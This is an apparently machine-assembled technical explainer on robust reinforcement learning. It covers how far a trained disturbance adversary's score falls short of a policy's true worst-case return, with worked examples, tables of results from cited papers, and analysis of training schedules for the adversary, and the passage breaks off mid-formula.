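# How far a trained adversary falls short of the true worst case in robust reinforcement learning

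## A policy, a disturbance adversary and the worst case between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Programs trained this way often fail when conditions change, for example when a robot carries more weight than it did in simulation, the floor has less grip, or a sensor reads slightly wrong. Robust reinforcement learning aims to prevent such failures. One standard method adds a second learned program, an adversary, that disturbs the system during training so that the first program learns to cope. Developers often report the score under that adversary as the worst case, although the adversary also learns imperfectly and a better one might have done more damage.

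### Policy and return

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes an MDP with five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a simulated walking robot, the state might be its joint angles and velocities, the action a set of motor commands, and the reward its forward speed. The agent chooses actions using a policy, π, which gives the probability of taking each action in a given state.

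The return is the total reward over a run, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Because the transitions are random, and often the policy is too, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximizes the expected return, J(π).

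### The disturbance game

Now add the adversary, ν. At every step the policy chooses an action, the adversary chooses a disturbance, and the next state depends on both. The policy collects the reward r and the adversary collects −r. Game theorists call this a two-player zero-sum Markov game. The expected return now depends on the pair, J(π, ν), and the robust training problem is to find

max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν).

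The minimum is over a disturbance set, which contains every disturbance the adversary may use. For a hopping robot, this could be every push on the foot up to a certain force. The limit on the disturbances' size is part of the problem's definition, because a strong enough adversary can make any policy fail, and an adversary with no force leaves ordinary reinforcement learning.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, turned the game into a practical training method, RARL for short. Both players are neural networks, and they take turns:

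1. Start both networks with random parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run the pair in the simulator, collect trajectories, and update the policy so that the return rises. Do this for a set number of iterations.
3. Hold the policy fixed. Run the pair again and update the adversary so that the return falls, also for a set number of iterations.
4. Go back to step 2, and repeat until the training converges or the budget runs out.

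RARL alternates between training the policy and the adversary because a policy trained against a fixed adversary could overfit to its behavior. Exact methods solve a small game at every iteration, which takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of actions. RARL avoids this by limiting the number of updates in step 3, so the adversary in any given round is only as good as its last few updates made it. Later methods change the schedule but keep the basic design. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes RARL as a dominant paradigm with a record of unstable training.

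Pinto and colleagues used the word robustness for several different results. They trained 50 RARL policies per task from different random seeds and compared them with policies from TRPO, the same learning algorithm without an adversary. On four of the five simulated tasks, the RARL policies had a better average return even without a disturbance. The fifth task, balancing a pendulum, was easy for both. The best single policies had closer scores. RARL's best scored 5,444 against TRPO's 5,093 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d, but was very slightly behind on Swimmer and Hopper. RARL policies also held up better when the robot's mass or the friction of the ground was changed.

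Only one of their tests comes near the worst case. They froze each policy, trained an adversary against it, and measured the return under that adversary. RARL also did better than the baseline here, which they attributed to its having trained against similar adversaries. The result is good evidence that RARL withstands such adversaries better than the baseline, but it doesn't show how low a more effective adversary could have pushed either method's return.

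### Worst-case return, found return and shortfall

For a fixed policy π, the worst-case return is the lowest expected return that any permitted adversary can force on it:

V(π) = min over ν of J(π, ν).

Finding the adversary that achieves this minimum is the inner problem, and an adversary that solves it exactly is a best response to π. When the policy is frozen, it becomes part of the environment, and the adversary faces an ordinary MDP with the reward's sign reversed. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, write out this reduction for finite games by averaging the transition rule over the fixed player's action probabilities, which leaves a transition rule for the other player alone. They add that several best responses may exist, but all of them lead to the same return. V(π) is therefore well defined.

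The reduction lets a tester use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm to look for a best response, but it does not make the search easy. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) presents a method that never trains an adversary explicitly, on the grounds that the extra sampling and computation would be too demanding or sometimes unavailable.

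What a tester actually has is some adversary ν̂ that training produced. The found return is J(π, ν̂), the expected return under it, and the shortfall is the difference:

e(π) = J(π, ν̂) − V(π).

This is the damage that the adversary failed to find. It is never negative, because V(π) is a minimum over all permitted adversaries and ν̂ is one of them. The return under a found adversary is therefore an upper limit on the worst-case return, and the damage it does is a lower limit on the worst-case damage. These limits are easy to mix up, especially because some papers count costs instead of rewards. In *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2023), for instance, the policy minimizes cost and the adversary maximizes it in the inner problem, so a found adversary gives a lower limit on the worst-case cost.

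The inequality requires that the adversary stay within the disturbance set, that the average over test runs be close to the true expectation, and that both terms use the same J. The second condition matters because a handful of unlucky runs can put a measured return below V(π). On the third, Pinto and colleagues define their game with a discount factor but write each player's objective as a plain sum of rewards, and an adversary that minimizes one of these need not minimize the other. An adversary taken directly from training may also have been weakened on purpose. Wu and colleagues add a risk term to their adversary's objective so that it eases off when the robot is already close to falling. That may well help the policy learn, but the return under such an adversary is a poor estimate of the minimum.

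We cannot compute e(π) directly because it depends on V(π), which is unknown, but a second adversary can give a lower bound. If the training adversary lowers the policy's return to 900 and a new one lowers it to 700, then e(π) is at least 200.

### Exploitability and the duality gap

Unlike the shortfall, which depends on both the policy and the adversary, exploitability depends only on the policy. The exploitability of a policy π is V* − V(π), which measures how far its worst case lies below the best worst case that any policy could secure. Here V* is the maximum of V over all policies. If the game has a well-defined value, V* equals that value.

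V* is hard to compute. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), who worked on games such as poker, chess and Go, observe in *Approximate Exploitability* that computing the value of a game is in general as hard as computing an optimal policy for it. Anyone who knew V* for a walking robot under disturbances would already have more or less solved the robust training problem. Finding V(π) requires much less, because the policy stays fixed and only the adversary varies. A tester can get an upper bound on V(π) by training one adversary, and can tighten it by training a stronger one, without knowing what the best possible policy would achieve.

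The value of the game does drop out if one scores the policy and the adversary jointly. The duality gap of the pair (π, ν̂) is the return that the best possible policy could get against ν̂, minus the return that the best possible adversary could force on π:

max over π′ of J(π′, ν̂) − min over ν′ of J(π, ν′).

Ding splits the gap into two parts, how far ν̂ falls short of an ideal adversary and how far π falls short of an ideal policy. V* appears in both parts with opposite signs, so it cancels when they are added. One can also split the gap at the found return, J(π, ν̂). The first part is then what the policy could still gain against this adversary, and the second is the shortfall, J(π, ν̂) − V(π). *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) uses this second split, with an extra regularization term inside J, and calls the second part a player's "exploitability".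 The word thus has at least two meanings in current papers, so it helps to check the formula before comparing numbers.

Suppose a policy earns 900 against its training adversary but only 600 against a best-responding one. Suppose also that the most any policy could guarantee is 750, and that a policy built to beat this training adversary would earn 1,000 against it.

| Quantity | Formula | Value | What one must know |
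|---|---|---|---|
| Found return | J(π, ν̂) | 900 | Average return in test runs with ν̂ |
| Worst-case return | V(π) | 600 | A best response to π |
| Shortfall | J(π, ν̂) − V(π) | 300 | The two returns above |
| Exploitability | V* − V(π) | 150 | V(π) and the value of the game, 750 |
| Duality gap | max J(π′, ν̂) − V(π) | 400 | Best responses to both π and ν̂ |

The 900 cannot be a worst-case return, because no policy can guarantee more than 750. Someone who knew V* would notice this, but in practice V* is unknown and 900 looks like a good result. Exploitability and shortfall can also differ widely. A policy that attains V* has zero exploitability, but its shortfall is still large if the adversary in the test is weak. The shortfall is zero when the adversary is a best response, even if the policy is very exploitable.

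In both splits, neither part of the duality gap can be negative, so the gap is an upper bound on both the shortfall and the exploitability. This is guaranteed only for the exact gap. Measuring the gap with two imperfect best responses underestimates it, and measured exploitability has the same problem.

The gap can reach zero only if the order in which the players commit doesn't matter, that is, if max-min equals min-max. Ding gives this equality for zero-sum Markov games, and Wu and colleagues state it for finite sets of states and actions. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) shows that it can fail when both players must use deterministic policies. When it fails, every pair of policy and adversary has a positive gap, even if the policy is the best available, but V(π) is unaffected.

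### Forces, actions and observations

Evidence about found and true worst cases comes from three lines of work, which differ in what the adversary touches.

Some adversaries act on the system itself. In RARL, the adversary pushes on a torso or a foot. In robust MDPs, the older mathematical framework that Wang and colleagues use, it picks the transition rule from an "ambiguity set". Dynamic programming can solve the problem if the adversary may choose the worst transition separately for each state and action. For general sets, Wang and colleagues note, the problem is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method for it is known. In a simpler variant, a robot's mass is unknown but constant, so the adversary chooses it once, before the run, and the inner problem is a search over masses. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) distinguishes these adversaries from domain randomization, which varies the environment's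 parameters during training without choosing the worst ones.

Second, the adversary may interfere with the policy's actions. Tessler and colleagues formalize two versions. In one, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability α, like an occasional sudden shove. In the other, the system always executes a weighted average of the two actions, with weight 1 − α on the policy's and α on the adversary's, more like a constant drag. They define a policy's value as the minimum over adversaries, the same V(π) as above.

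The third kind of adversary falsifies the policy's observations and leaves the environment unchanged. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives each true state s a set B(s) of permitted false readings. The policy chooses its action from the false reading, but the next state depends on that action and the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) points out that such an attack does harm only if it changes the policy's action, whereas a change to the dynamics alters the rest of the run directly. Even so, in a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is optimal without an adversary gets no reward once the adversary falsifies its readings, while a policy that picks actions at random is unaffected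 and still gets some.

Under observation attacks, V(π) is also better defined than exploitability. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed policy has a worst-case value, and that an iterative calculation converges to it. Each iteration updates every state's value using the false reading that minimizes the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best from every state, so the best worst case may depend on where the run starts.

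Any of these disturbance sets can misrepresent reality by leaving out the true dynamics or including conditions that would never occur. Whether the set is realistic is a separate question from how bad the worst case within it is, and a trained adversary can help answer only the second.

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that a small collection of learned attackers can make a policy look more robust than it is. They used a simple observation set, in which the adversary may shift each component of the reading by at most ε.

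## How a weak adversary distorts the score and the choice of policy

Andam and colleagues traced the problem to hyperparameters, the settings that govern how an attacker learns. The settings that produced the strongest attacker against one policy were often ineffective against another. A small, fixed set of attackers may therefore come close to one policy's worst case but fall far short of another's.

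A weak adversary makes the reported worst case too favorable. Because the shortfall differs from policy to policy, ranking policies by the lowest return the adversary found can also pick the wrong one. If the adversary missed exactly 200 points of damage on every policy, every reported worst case would be wrong, but the policies would still be in the right order.

With a weak adversary, almost all of a policy's measured worst-case score can be error. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested standard policies for the Hopper robot against several adversaries that falsify observations, all with the same limit on the size of the change. The policies earned an average return of 3,081 undisturbed, 2,923 under random noise, and 1,763 under an attack designed to change the policy's action as much as possible. They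 earned only 79 against SA-RL, which trains a neural network by reinforcement learning to minimize the policy's return. Testing with random noise alone would have overstated the worst-case return by at least 2,844. SA-RL isn't always the strongest adversary. On the Walker2d robot, policies earned 719 against it and 336 against PA-AD, another learned adversary.

### A two-step example

Suppose a robot runs for two steps and an adversary may push it once in each. Under the fast policy, the robot earns 10 points if the adversary does nothing. In the first step the robot is still picking up speed, so if pushed it loses 2 points and slows down, and if pushed again in the second step it loses only 1 more. If the adversary waits, the robot reaches full speed, and a push in the second step tips it over, so it loses 9 points.

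A greedy adversary compares only the immediate damage, which is 2 for pushing and 0 for waiting. It pushes at once and does 3 points of damage in total, so the found return is 7. A patient adversary works backward from the last step and compares the total damage, which is 2 + 1 = 3 for pushing now and 0 + 9 = 9 for waiting. It waits, and the policy earns 1.

The careful policy is slower. It earns 8 when undisturbed, 6 under the greedy adversary and 5 under the patient one. Suppose no permitted adversary lowers either policy's score more than the patient one does.

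| Policy | Undisturbed | Greedy adversary (found return) | Patient adversary (worst case) | Shortfall of the greedy adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Careful | 8 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Against the greedy adversary, the fast policy scores 7 and the careful policy scores 6, so training selects the fast policy, with a reported worst case of 7. Its true worst-case score is 1, compared with 5 for the careful policy.

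Greedy adversaries, which choose each disturbance separately, are common in practice. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls them "myopic" and proves that several widely used ones can fail to find the strongest adversary. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier greedy attack made two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, stop, which left them with less than a tenth of their normal reward. An adversary that learned to minimize the total return made them run backward, and the return became strongly negative.

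### Where the shortfall comes from

The greedy adversary fails because it has the wrong objective. An adversary with the right objective can still fail if its training stops too early or gets stuck, or if it cannot represent the best response. Measurement noise adds a separate error.

Sun and colleagues ran into the problem of early stopping on Atari games. In theory, the best solution to SA-RL's objective is a best response, but SA-RL has to learn which of a great many possible false images to show at every moment. PA-AD learns only which action to push the policy toward, and a separate calculation finds the image that does it. After the same number of training steps as PA-AD, SA-RL had barely started to work. In Pong, the policy scored 21 undisturbed and 20 under SA-RL, which on its own would suggest that the policy was almost perfectly robust, but PA-AD brought the score down to −21, the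 lowest possible.

Longer training doesn't help an adversary at a local optimum, where every small change makes it worse. This can happen even in the two-step example. Suppose the adversary waits in the first step with probability p and, if it has waited, pushes in the second with probability q. If it pushes early, it always takes the extra point afterward. Its expected damage to the fast policy is

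3(1 − p) + 9pq.

Raising p increases the damage only when q is above 1/3, because waiting helps the adversary only if a push is likely to follow. If p and q both start at 0.1, gradient ascent drives p down to zero. The adversary then never meets the robot at full speed, so it has no data from which to learn the late push. It behaves like the greedy adversary, with the same shortfall of 6, even though its objective is total damage. If both probabilities start at 0.5, the adversary learns the patient strategy.

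Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, attribute this kind of failure to poor exploration. Most learned adversaries explore only by adding random noise to their outputs. The researchers gave theirs extra rewards for exploring, such as for reaching states it had not yet seen. One policy they tested, trained with a defense called WocaR, had learned to walk with its body lowered. SA-RL could neither make it fall nor slow it down, but the new adversary made it lean forward and fall. Over four tasks, the new adversaries cut the performance of WocaR policies by 34–54%.

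Training the policy and the adversary together can also get stuck at a local equilibrium, where neither gains from a small change. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) attacked policies that had learned competitive games by self-play. It argues that new adversaries should succeed even against policies at such an equilibrium, because they start from random parameters that probably lie outside the region where training would lead back to it.

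Some adversaries can't express the best response, however long they train. For example, an adversary that sees the robot's posture but not its speed can't tell the first step from the second. Without randomizing, it can only push in both steps, for 3 points of damage, or in neither, for none. If it instead pushes with probability q in each step, the expected damage is 11q − 8q², which peaks at about 3.8 when q is 11/16, compared with 9 for the best response.

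An adversary can also be weak because it lacks memory. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues reduce the inner problem to an ordinary MDP, they assume that the policy acts on the current observation alone. A recurrent network's next action also depends on the summary it carries of earlier observations, so an adversary that sees only the robot's current state may be unable to time its disturbances well.

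Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, raise a similar objection to methods that search for the worst dynamics. They argue that in practice such a search covers a finite set of candidates, and the worst case may lie between them. This applies most clearly to a list of sampled simulators. A network that outputs continuous forces isn't limited to a list, but it may never output the most damaging ones.

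A limit on the adversary can weaken training even if an adversary with the same limit could exploit the finished policy in a later test. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. A deterministic adversary always blows the same way in a given state, so the robot learns to lean against the wind. The usual random adversary adds Gaussian noise around one value. With little noise the robot can still lean against the wind, and with a lot of noise the gusts cancel out on average. Neither adversary can represent a strong, steady wind that might come from either side. Once the policy is frozen, a steady wind from the unexpected side may be enough to defeat it, and a very simple network can produce that wind. In their experiments,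 Vinitsky and colleagues found that policies trained against a single adversary were highly exploitable by new adversaries.

The remaining source is finite-sample noise, because the found return is an average over a limited number of test runs. If the returns have standard deviation σ, the average of N independent runs has a standard error of σ/√N. This error can have either sign, so it can hide part of the shortfall or exaggerate it. Noise during the adversary's training, by contrast, can only leave the adversary further from a best response. More test runs reduce the measurement error but not the shortfall itself.

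### How much the wrong choice can cost

Write F(π) for the found return of a policy, so that F(π) = V(π) + e(π). The adversary may be a different one for each policy. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest found return and π* the one with the highest worst-case return. By definition, π̂ does at least as well as π* on found return:

F(π̂) ≥ F(π*)

V(π̂) + e(π̂) ≥ V(π*) + e(π*)

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ e(π̂) − e(π*).

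The left side of the last line is the worst-case return lost by choosing the wrong policy, which is also the exploitability of π̂. In the two-step example it is 5 − 1 = 4, and the limit on the right is 6 − 1 = 5. They differ by 1 because the derivation drops the fast policy's lead in found return, which is 7 − 6 = 1.

A shortfall on π* reduces the possible loss, because it makes the best policy look better and so more likely to be chosen. Since e(π*) can't be negative, the loss is also never more than e(π̂), which involves only the chosen policy. Using this bound requires an upper limit on e(π̂). New adversaries can only give a lower limit, so the upper limit has to come from a certificate, which is a proved lower limit on V(π̂).

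If every shortfall lies between 0 and ε, the loss is at most ε. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) derives a limit of 2ε for estimates that may be off by ε in either direction. The limit is lower for found returns because, apart from noise, they can only be too high.

The derivation also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest found return. If π̂ falls short of that maximum by ξ, the limit rises by ξ. A stronger adversary may reduce e(π̂) but increase ξ. Li and colleagues found that training against the strongest adversaries creates many points where progress stalls. On Hopper, the resulting policies had a much better worst result than standard ones, but scored only 2,101 when undisturbed, compared with 3,081 for the standard policies.

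### Why training favors a large shortfall

The found return F is the sum of the worst case V and the shortfall e, so a one-point increase in either raises F by one point. Among policies with the same worst case, a search for the highest F therefore picks the one on which the adversary falls furthest short. The fast policy won because its shortfall was 5 points larger and its worst case only 4 points lower.

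The same thing happens whenever someone maximizes an imperfect estimate. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a general limit on the loss and show that overestimating a single bad option can be enough to ruin the choice, while underestimating most options does little harm as long as one good option has a reasonably accurate score. In robust training, whenever the adversary falls short of the worst case, the policy's score is an overestimate, and the search covers an enormous number of policies.

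The overestimate can also come from a flawed formula rather than an adversary. In a small decision problem in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a flawed formula for the average of the worst outcomes gives two actions a value of 100 when their true value is 0, and the decision maker chooses one of them. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) warn of the same effect in image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They use a model's "obscurity" to an attack to mean the damage that the attack fails to find.

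Noise alone can cause a milder version of this problem, which *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) calls the optimizer's curse. In its example, an agent can reach a state with many actions, each with an average reward of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the agent tries ten of them once each, the best one will appear to be worth about 1.4 on average. Sampling that action again would reveal the error, but new runs against the same weak adversary would reproduce the inflated score, so correcting for sampling noise does not remove the shortfall.

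Hyperparameter tuning can have the same bias. Researchers usually keep the settings that give the highest return, but Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a high return against an adversary may only mean that the adversary was weak. They chose their settings using a separate group of tasks with altered mass and friction.

Sun and colleagues' results include a real reversal. They compared ATLA, which trains a policy in alternation with an SA-RL adversary, with their own PA-ATLA, which uses PA-AD instead. They then tested both against new adversaries of both types, with these average returns:

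| Robot | ATLA under SA-RL | PA-ATLA under SA-RL | ATLA under PA-AD | PA-ATLA under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,529 | 1,232 | 2,521 |
| Walker | 3,663 | 3,450 | 1,224 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,058 | 4,872 | 2,576 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 3,694 | 220 | 2,986 |

A tester with only SA-RL would have preferred ATLA to PA-ATLA on all four robots, although ATLA's leads are only about two standard errors. Under PA-AD, PA-ATLA leads on all four by much more than noise could explain. It also leads if one takes the lower of the two results for each policy. On Ant, SA-RL missed at least 3,545 points of damage to the ATLA policy and at least 708 to the PA-ATLA policy. Each method did better against the type of adversary it had trained with, so I would not treat PA-AD as the true worst case either. Against PA-ATLA on Hopper, PA-AD missed at least 992 points of damage that SA-RL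 found.

### When a slightly weak adversary does little harm

Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, study systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where the inner problem often has an exact solution. A one-dimensional case shows how small the shortfall can be. Let x be a machine's distance from its target, and let w be the disturbance. With the policy fixed, the distance changes according to

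x′ = 0.8x + w,

starting from x = 1. Each step costs x² − 50w², and the total is the sum over all steps. The policy tries to keep this cost low and the adversary tries to raise it, so here the found cost lies below the worst-case cost. The term 50w² is a price the adversary pays for force, in place of a fixed limit.

Suppose the adversary uses w = lx, where l is its gain. The distance is then multiplied by 0.8 + l at every step, and the costs form a geometric series with the sum

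C(l) = (1 − 50l²) / (1 − (0.8 + l)²).

Without a disturbance, the cost is 1/0.36 = 2.778. Zhang, Hu and Başar's formula for the best response gives l = 0.0539 for the worst disturbance, which raises the cost by 0.378 to 3.156.

| Adversary's gain, as a share of the best gain | Cost | Share of the added cost it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.778 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.048 | 28% |
| 90% | 3.151 | 1.3% |
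| 100% | 3.156 | 0% |

An adversary with 90% of the best gain misses only about 1% of the added cost because the curve is flat at its peak. If the gain is off by a small amount δ, the first-order term in the cost is zero, and what remains is

C(l* + δ) ≈ C(l*) + ½C″(l*)δ²,

where l* is the best gain and C″ is negative. Halving the error in the gain cuts the missed cost to about a quarter. Kim and Sreenath prove a similar result for their method, in which the adversary predicts a single number that controls how heavily bad outcomes count. An error of δ in that number changes the value computed in one update by at most a constant times δ².

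Stopping early also does little harm here. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that, with a suitable step size, their gradient method converges to the best gain at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor with each update. This holds only for a policy to which a best response exists. In the example above, if the penalty on force drops from 50 to below 25, the adversary can raise the cost without limit by bringing l close to 0.2, so any finite cost it finds is infinitely far from the worst case.

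Walking robots usually lack this single smooth peak. In the two-step example, pushing early is one peak and waiting to tip the robot over is another. No small change would help an adversary on the lower peak, so its training curve levels off just as it would at a best response. The fact that some robots could be made either to stop or to run backward also suggests more than one peak. The second-order rule describes an adversary close to the highest peak, and a flat training curve doesn't show that the adversary is close to that peak.

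The best response may also lie at the edge of the disturbance set, where more force would do more damage but isn't permitted. The damage an adversary misses is then first-order in the force it leaves unused. If damage is proportional to force, an adversary that uses 90% of the permitted force misses 10% of the damage.

Falls make the problem worse because the damage jumps once a push is strong enough to tip the robot over. If that takes 100 newtons, an adversary that pushes with 90 may miss nearly all of the damage. With random variation between runs, the average damage rises steeply instead of all at once, but a small error in the force can still matter a great deal. A fall that ends the episode also removes all later reward. In a run of 1,000 steps with equal reward at each, a fall after step 100 removes 90% of the return, and an adversary that never causes a fall gets no sign that it could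 do this damage.

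## How accurately to solve for the adversary during training

If the adversary never makes the robot fall during training, nothing trains the policy to stay upright under attack. A more accurate adversary would help, but training it uses updates and simulator runs that could have gone to the policy. For problems with finitely many states and actions, researchers have worked out how much accuracy is enough. Their guarantees don't carry over to neural networks, but we can still use their reasoning to understand when accuracy matters and how much computation it takes.

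### A tolerance that shrinks at every step

Wang and colleagues built their 2023 algorithm, Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient (DRPG), around this trade-off. The adversary picks a transition rule p from a permitted set. The paper counts costs, so J(π, p) is a cost here and the shortfall is the worst-case cost minus the found cost. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting policy π₀, a number of steps T, step sizes αₜ, and tolerances εₜ that satisfy εₜ₊₁ ≤ γεₜ, where γ is the discount factor.
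2. At step t, hold πₜ fixed and search for a rule pₜ whose cost is within εₜ of the worst: J(πₜ, pₜ) ≥ max over p of J(πₜ, p) − εₜ.
3. Hold pₜ fixed and take one gradient step that lowers the policy's cost: πₜ₊₁ = Proj(πₜ − αₜ∇J(πₜ, pₜ)). The policy is a table of probabilities, and the gradient step can leave entries that are negative or don't sum to 1. Proj replaces the result with the nearest valid table.
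4. After T steps, return the policy with the lowest found cost.

The tolerance εₜ is therefore a cap on the shortfall at step t. With ε₀ = 1 and γ = 0.9, it falls below 0.01 after 44 steps:

| Step t | Tolerance εₜ | Adversary updates needed, relative to step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 68 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 556 |
| 44 | 0.0097 | about 10,600 |

The last column follows from the paper's limit for its own inner search, in which the number of updates grows as 1/εₜ². That limit is too large to use as a budget, since it comes to at least 200 trillion updates for five states, six actions and a tolerance of 0.01. Experimenters use a simpler rule. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, followed the 2023 setup and stopped each inner search after 200 updates, or earlier if the relative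 change between updates fell below 10⁻⁴.

A better inner search greatly reduces the computation the schedule requires. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an inner search whose error shrinks by a constant factor per update, provided its step sizes grow fast enough. Each tightening of the tolerance from εₜ to 0.9εₜ then adds a fixed number of updates instead of multiplying the total.

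### What the theorem guarantees

The worst-case cost of a policy π is Φ(π), and the lowest worst-case cost of any policy is Φ*. The 2023 theorem uses a constant step size proportional to 1/√T and allows ε₀ to be as large as √T. It guarantees a policy π with Φ(π) within ε of Φ* after on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps, so halving the error can take 16 times as many steps.

ε₀ can be large. If each step costs at most 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can have a total discounted cost above 10. With T = 10,000, the first tolerance may be 100, and any adversary is acceptable for the first 22 steps.

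Wang and colleagues state the result for any compact (closed and bounded) set of transition rules, provided some method can carry out step 2. Their own inner search also requires the set to be convex and rectangular. A set is rectangular if the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others.

The proof has to deal with corners in Φ. Suppose a delivery robot takes the left corridor with probability a and the right one with probability 1 − a. An adversary blocks one corridor, and the robot pays a cost of 1 if it chose that one. The worst-case cost is

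Φ(a) = max(a, 1 − a),

which is lowest at a = ½. Its slope is −1 to the left of that point and +1 to the right. Convergence proofs usually show that the gradient shrinks toward zero, and here it never does.

Wang and colleagues therefore measure progress on a smoothed copy of Φ called the Moreau envelope. In the form that Lin and colleagues give, it is

Φₑ(π) = min over π′ of [Φ(π′) + ℓ‖π − π′‖²],

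where ℓ is large enough to make the bracket convex in π′. For the corridors with ℓ = 5, the envelope replaces the corner with the parabola ½ + 5(a − ½)² wherever a is within 0.1 of ½. The minimum stays where it was, and the gradient now shrinks on the way to it. Wang and colleagues prove that Φ(π) − Φ* is at most a constant times the size of the envelope's gradient at π, so a policy where the envelope is nearly flat is close to the best possible. The envelope appears only in the proof, and the algorithm never computes it.

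The algorithm's last line can return a bad policy because it scores each policy against that policy's own pₜ, as the 2024 version states explicitly. Suppose training starts at a = 1 with ε₀ = 1. An adversary that blocks the empty right corridor is within the tolerance, and the found cost is 0. No later policy can beat that, so the algorithm returns a = 1, whose true worst-case cost is 1, the highest possible. Proofs of this kind bound an average over all T policies, which ensures that at least one is good but doesn't identify it. Anyone choosing among saved policies should first search for the adversary again, with equal effort for each policy.

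### How fast the tolerance must shrink

The 2024 paper's analysis starts from an inequality that shows where the tolerance enters:

Φ(πₜ) − Φ* ≤ [J(πₜ, pₜ) − J(π*, pₜ)] + εₜ,

where π* is the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. The bracket is what πₜ loses to π* against the current adversary, and better policy updates can reduce it. The tolerance is added on top. Averaged over training, the adversary's inaccuracy therefore contributes at most the average tolerance. Here is that average for three schedules with T = 1,000:

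| Tolerance at step t | Average over 1,000 steps | Last tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9ᵗ | 0.010 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 1/(t + 1) | 0.0075 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 throughout | 0.010 | 0.01 |

By this measure the geometric schedule is no better than the other two, although it requires an extremely accurate adversary by the end. It does better than a constant tolerance if training continues indefinitely, because a constant tolerance leaves a permanent error. In the corridor example, suppose the adversary blocks each side with probability ½. The found cost is then ½ whatever the policy does, so the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't move. At a = ½ + ε, the shortfall is exactly ε, which a constant tolerance of ε permits, so the policy stays ε above the best worst-case cost forever.

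The 2024 paper also states a faster rate, of order 1/ε steps, for policy step sizes that grow at least tenfold per step when γ = 0.9. This rate fails in the corridor example, even with an exact adversary. If the policy starts at a = 0.9 with a large first step, the adversary blocks the left corridor and the policy jumps to a = 0. The adversary then blocks the right corridor, the policy jumps to a = 1, and the cycle repeats without end. The best policy visited is the first, which has a cost of 0.9 when 0.5 is achievable. One step of the printed proof amounts to assuming that a policy update never lowers the cost against the current adversary. DRPG's small constant steps avoid the problem because they leave the policy hovering close to a = ½.

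*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, December 2026) gives a much faster rate but assumes more. It studies systems that follow a differential equation, with an adversary that chooses some of the equation's parameters. The tolerance for the adversary's error must shrink at least as fast as the policy's own error, by a factor of e⁻ᶜ per step, where c is the policy's convergence rate. Finding a policy within ε of the best then takes on the order of log(1/ε) policy updates and log²(1/ε) gradient evaluations in total, most of them for the adversary. If the gradients come from simulated runs, each evaluation needs about log(1/ε)/ε runs. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the gradient evaluations by 9 and the total runs by about 2,700. A rate of 1/ε⁴ would multiply the steps by 100 million.

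Two of the assumptions carry most of the weight. One is that the adversary settles down, with each change affecting the cost by less than the one before. An exact adversary in the corridor example never settles, because it switches sides whenever the policy crosses a = ½. The other is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

½‖gradient‖² ≥ μ × (distance from the optimal cost),

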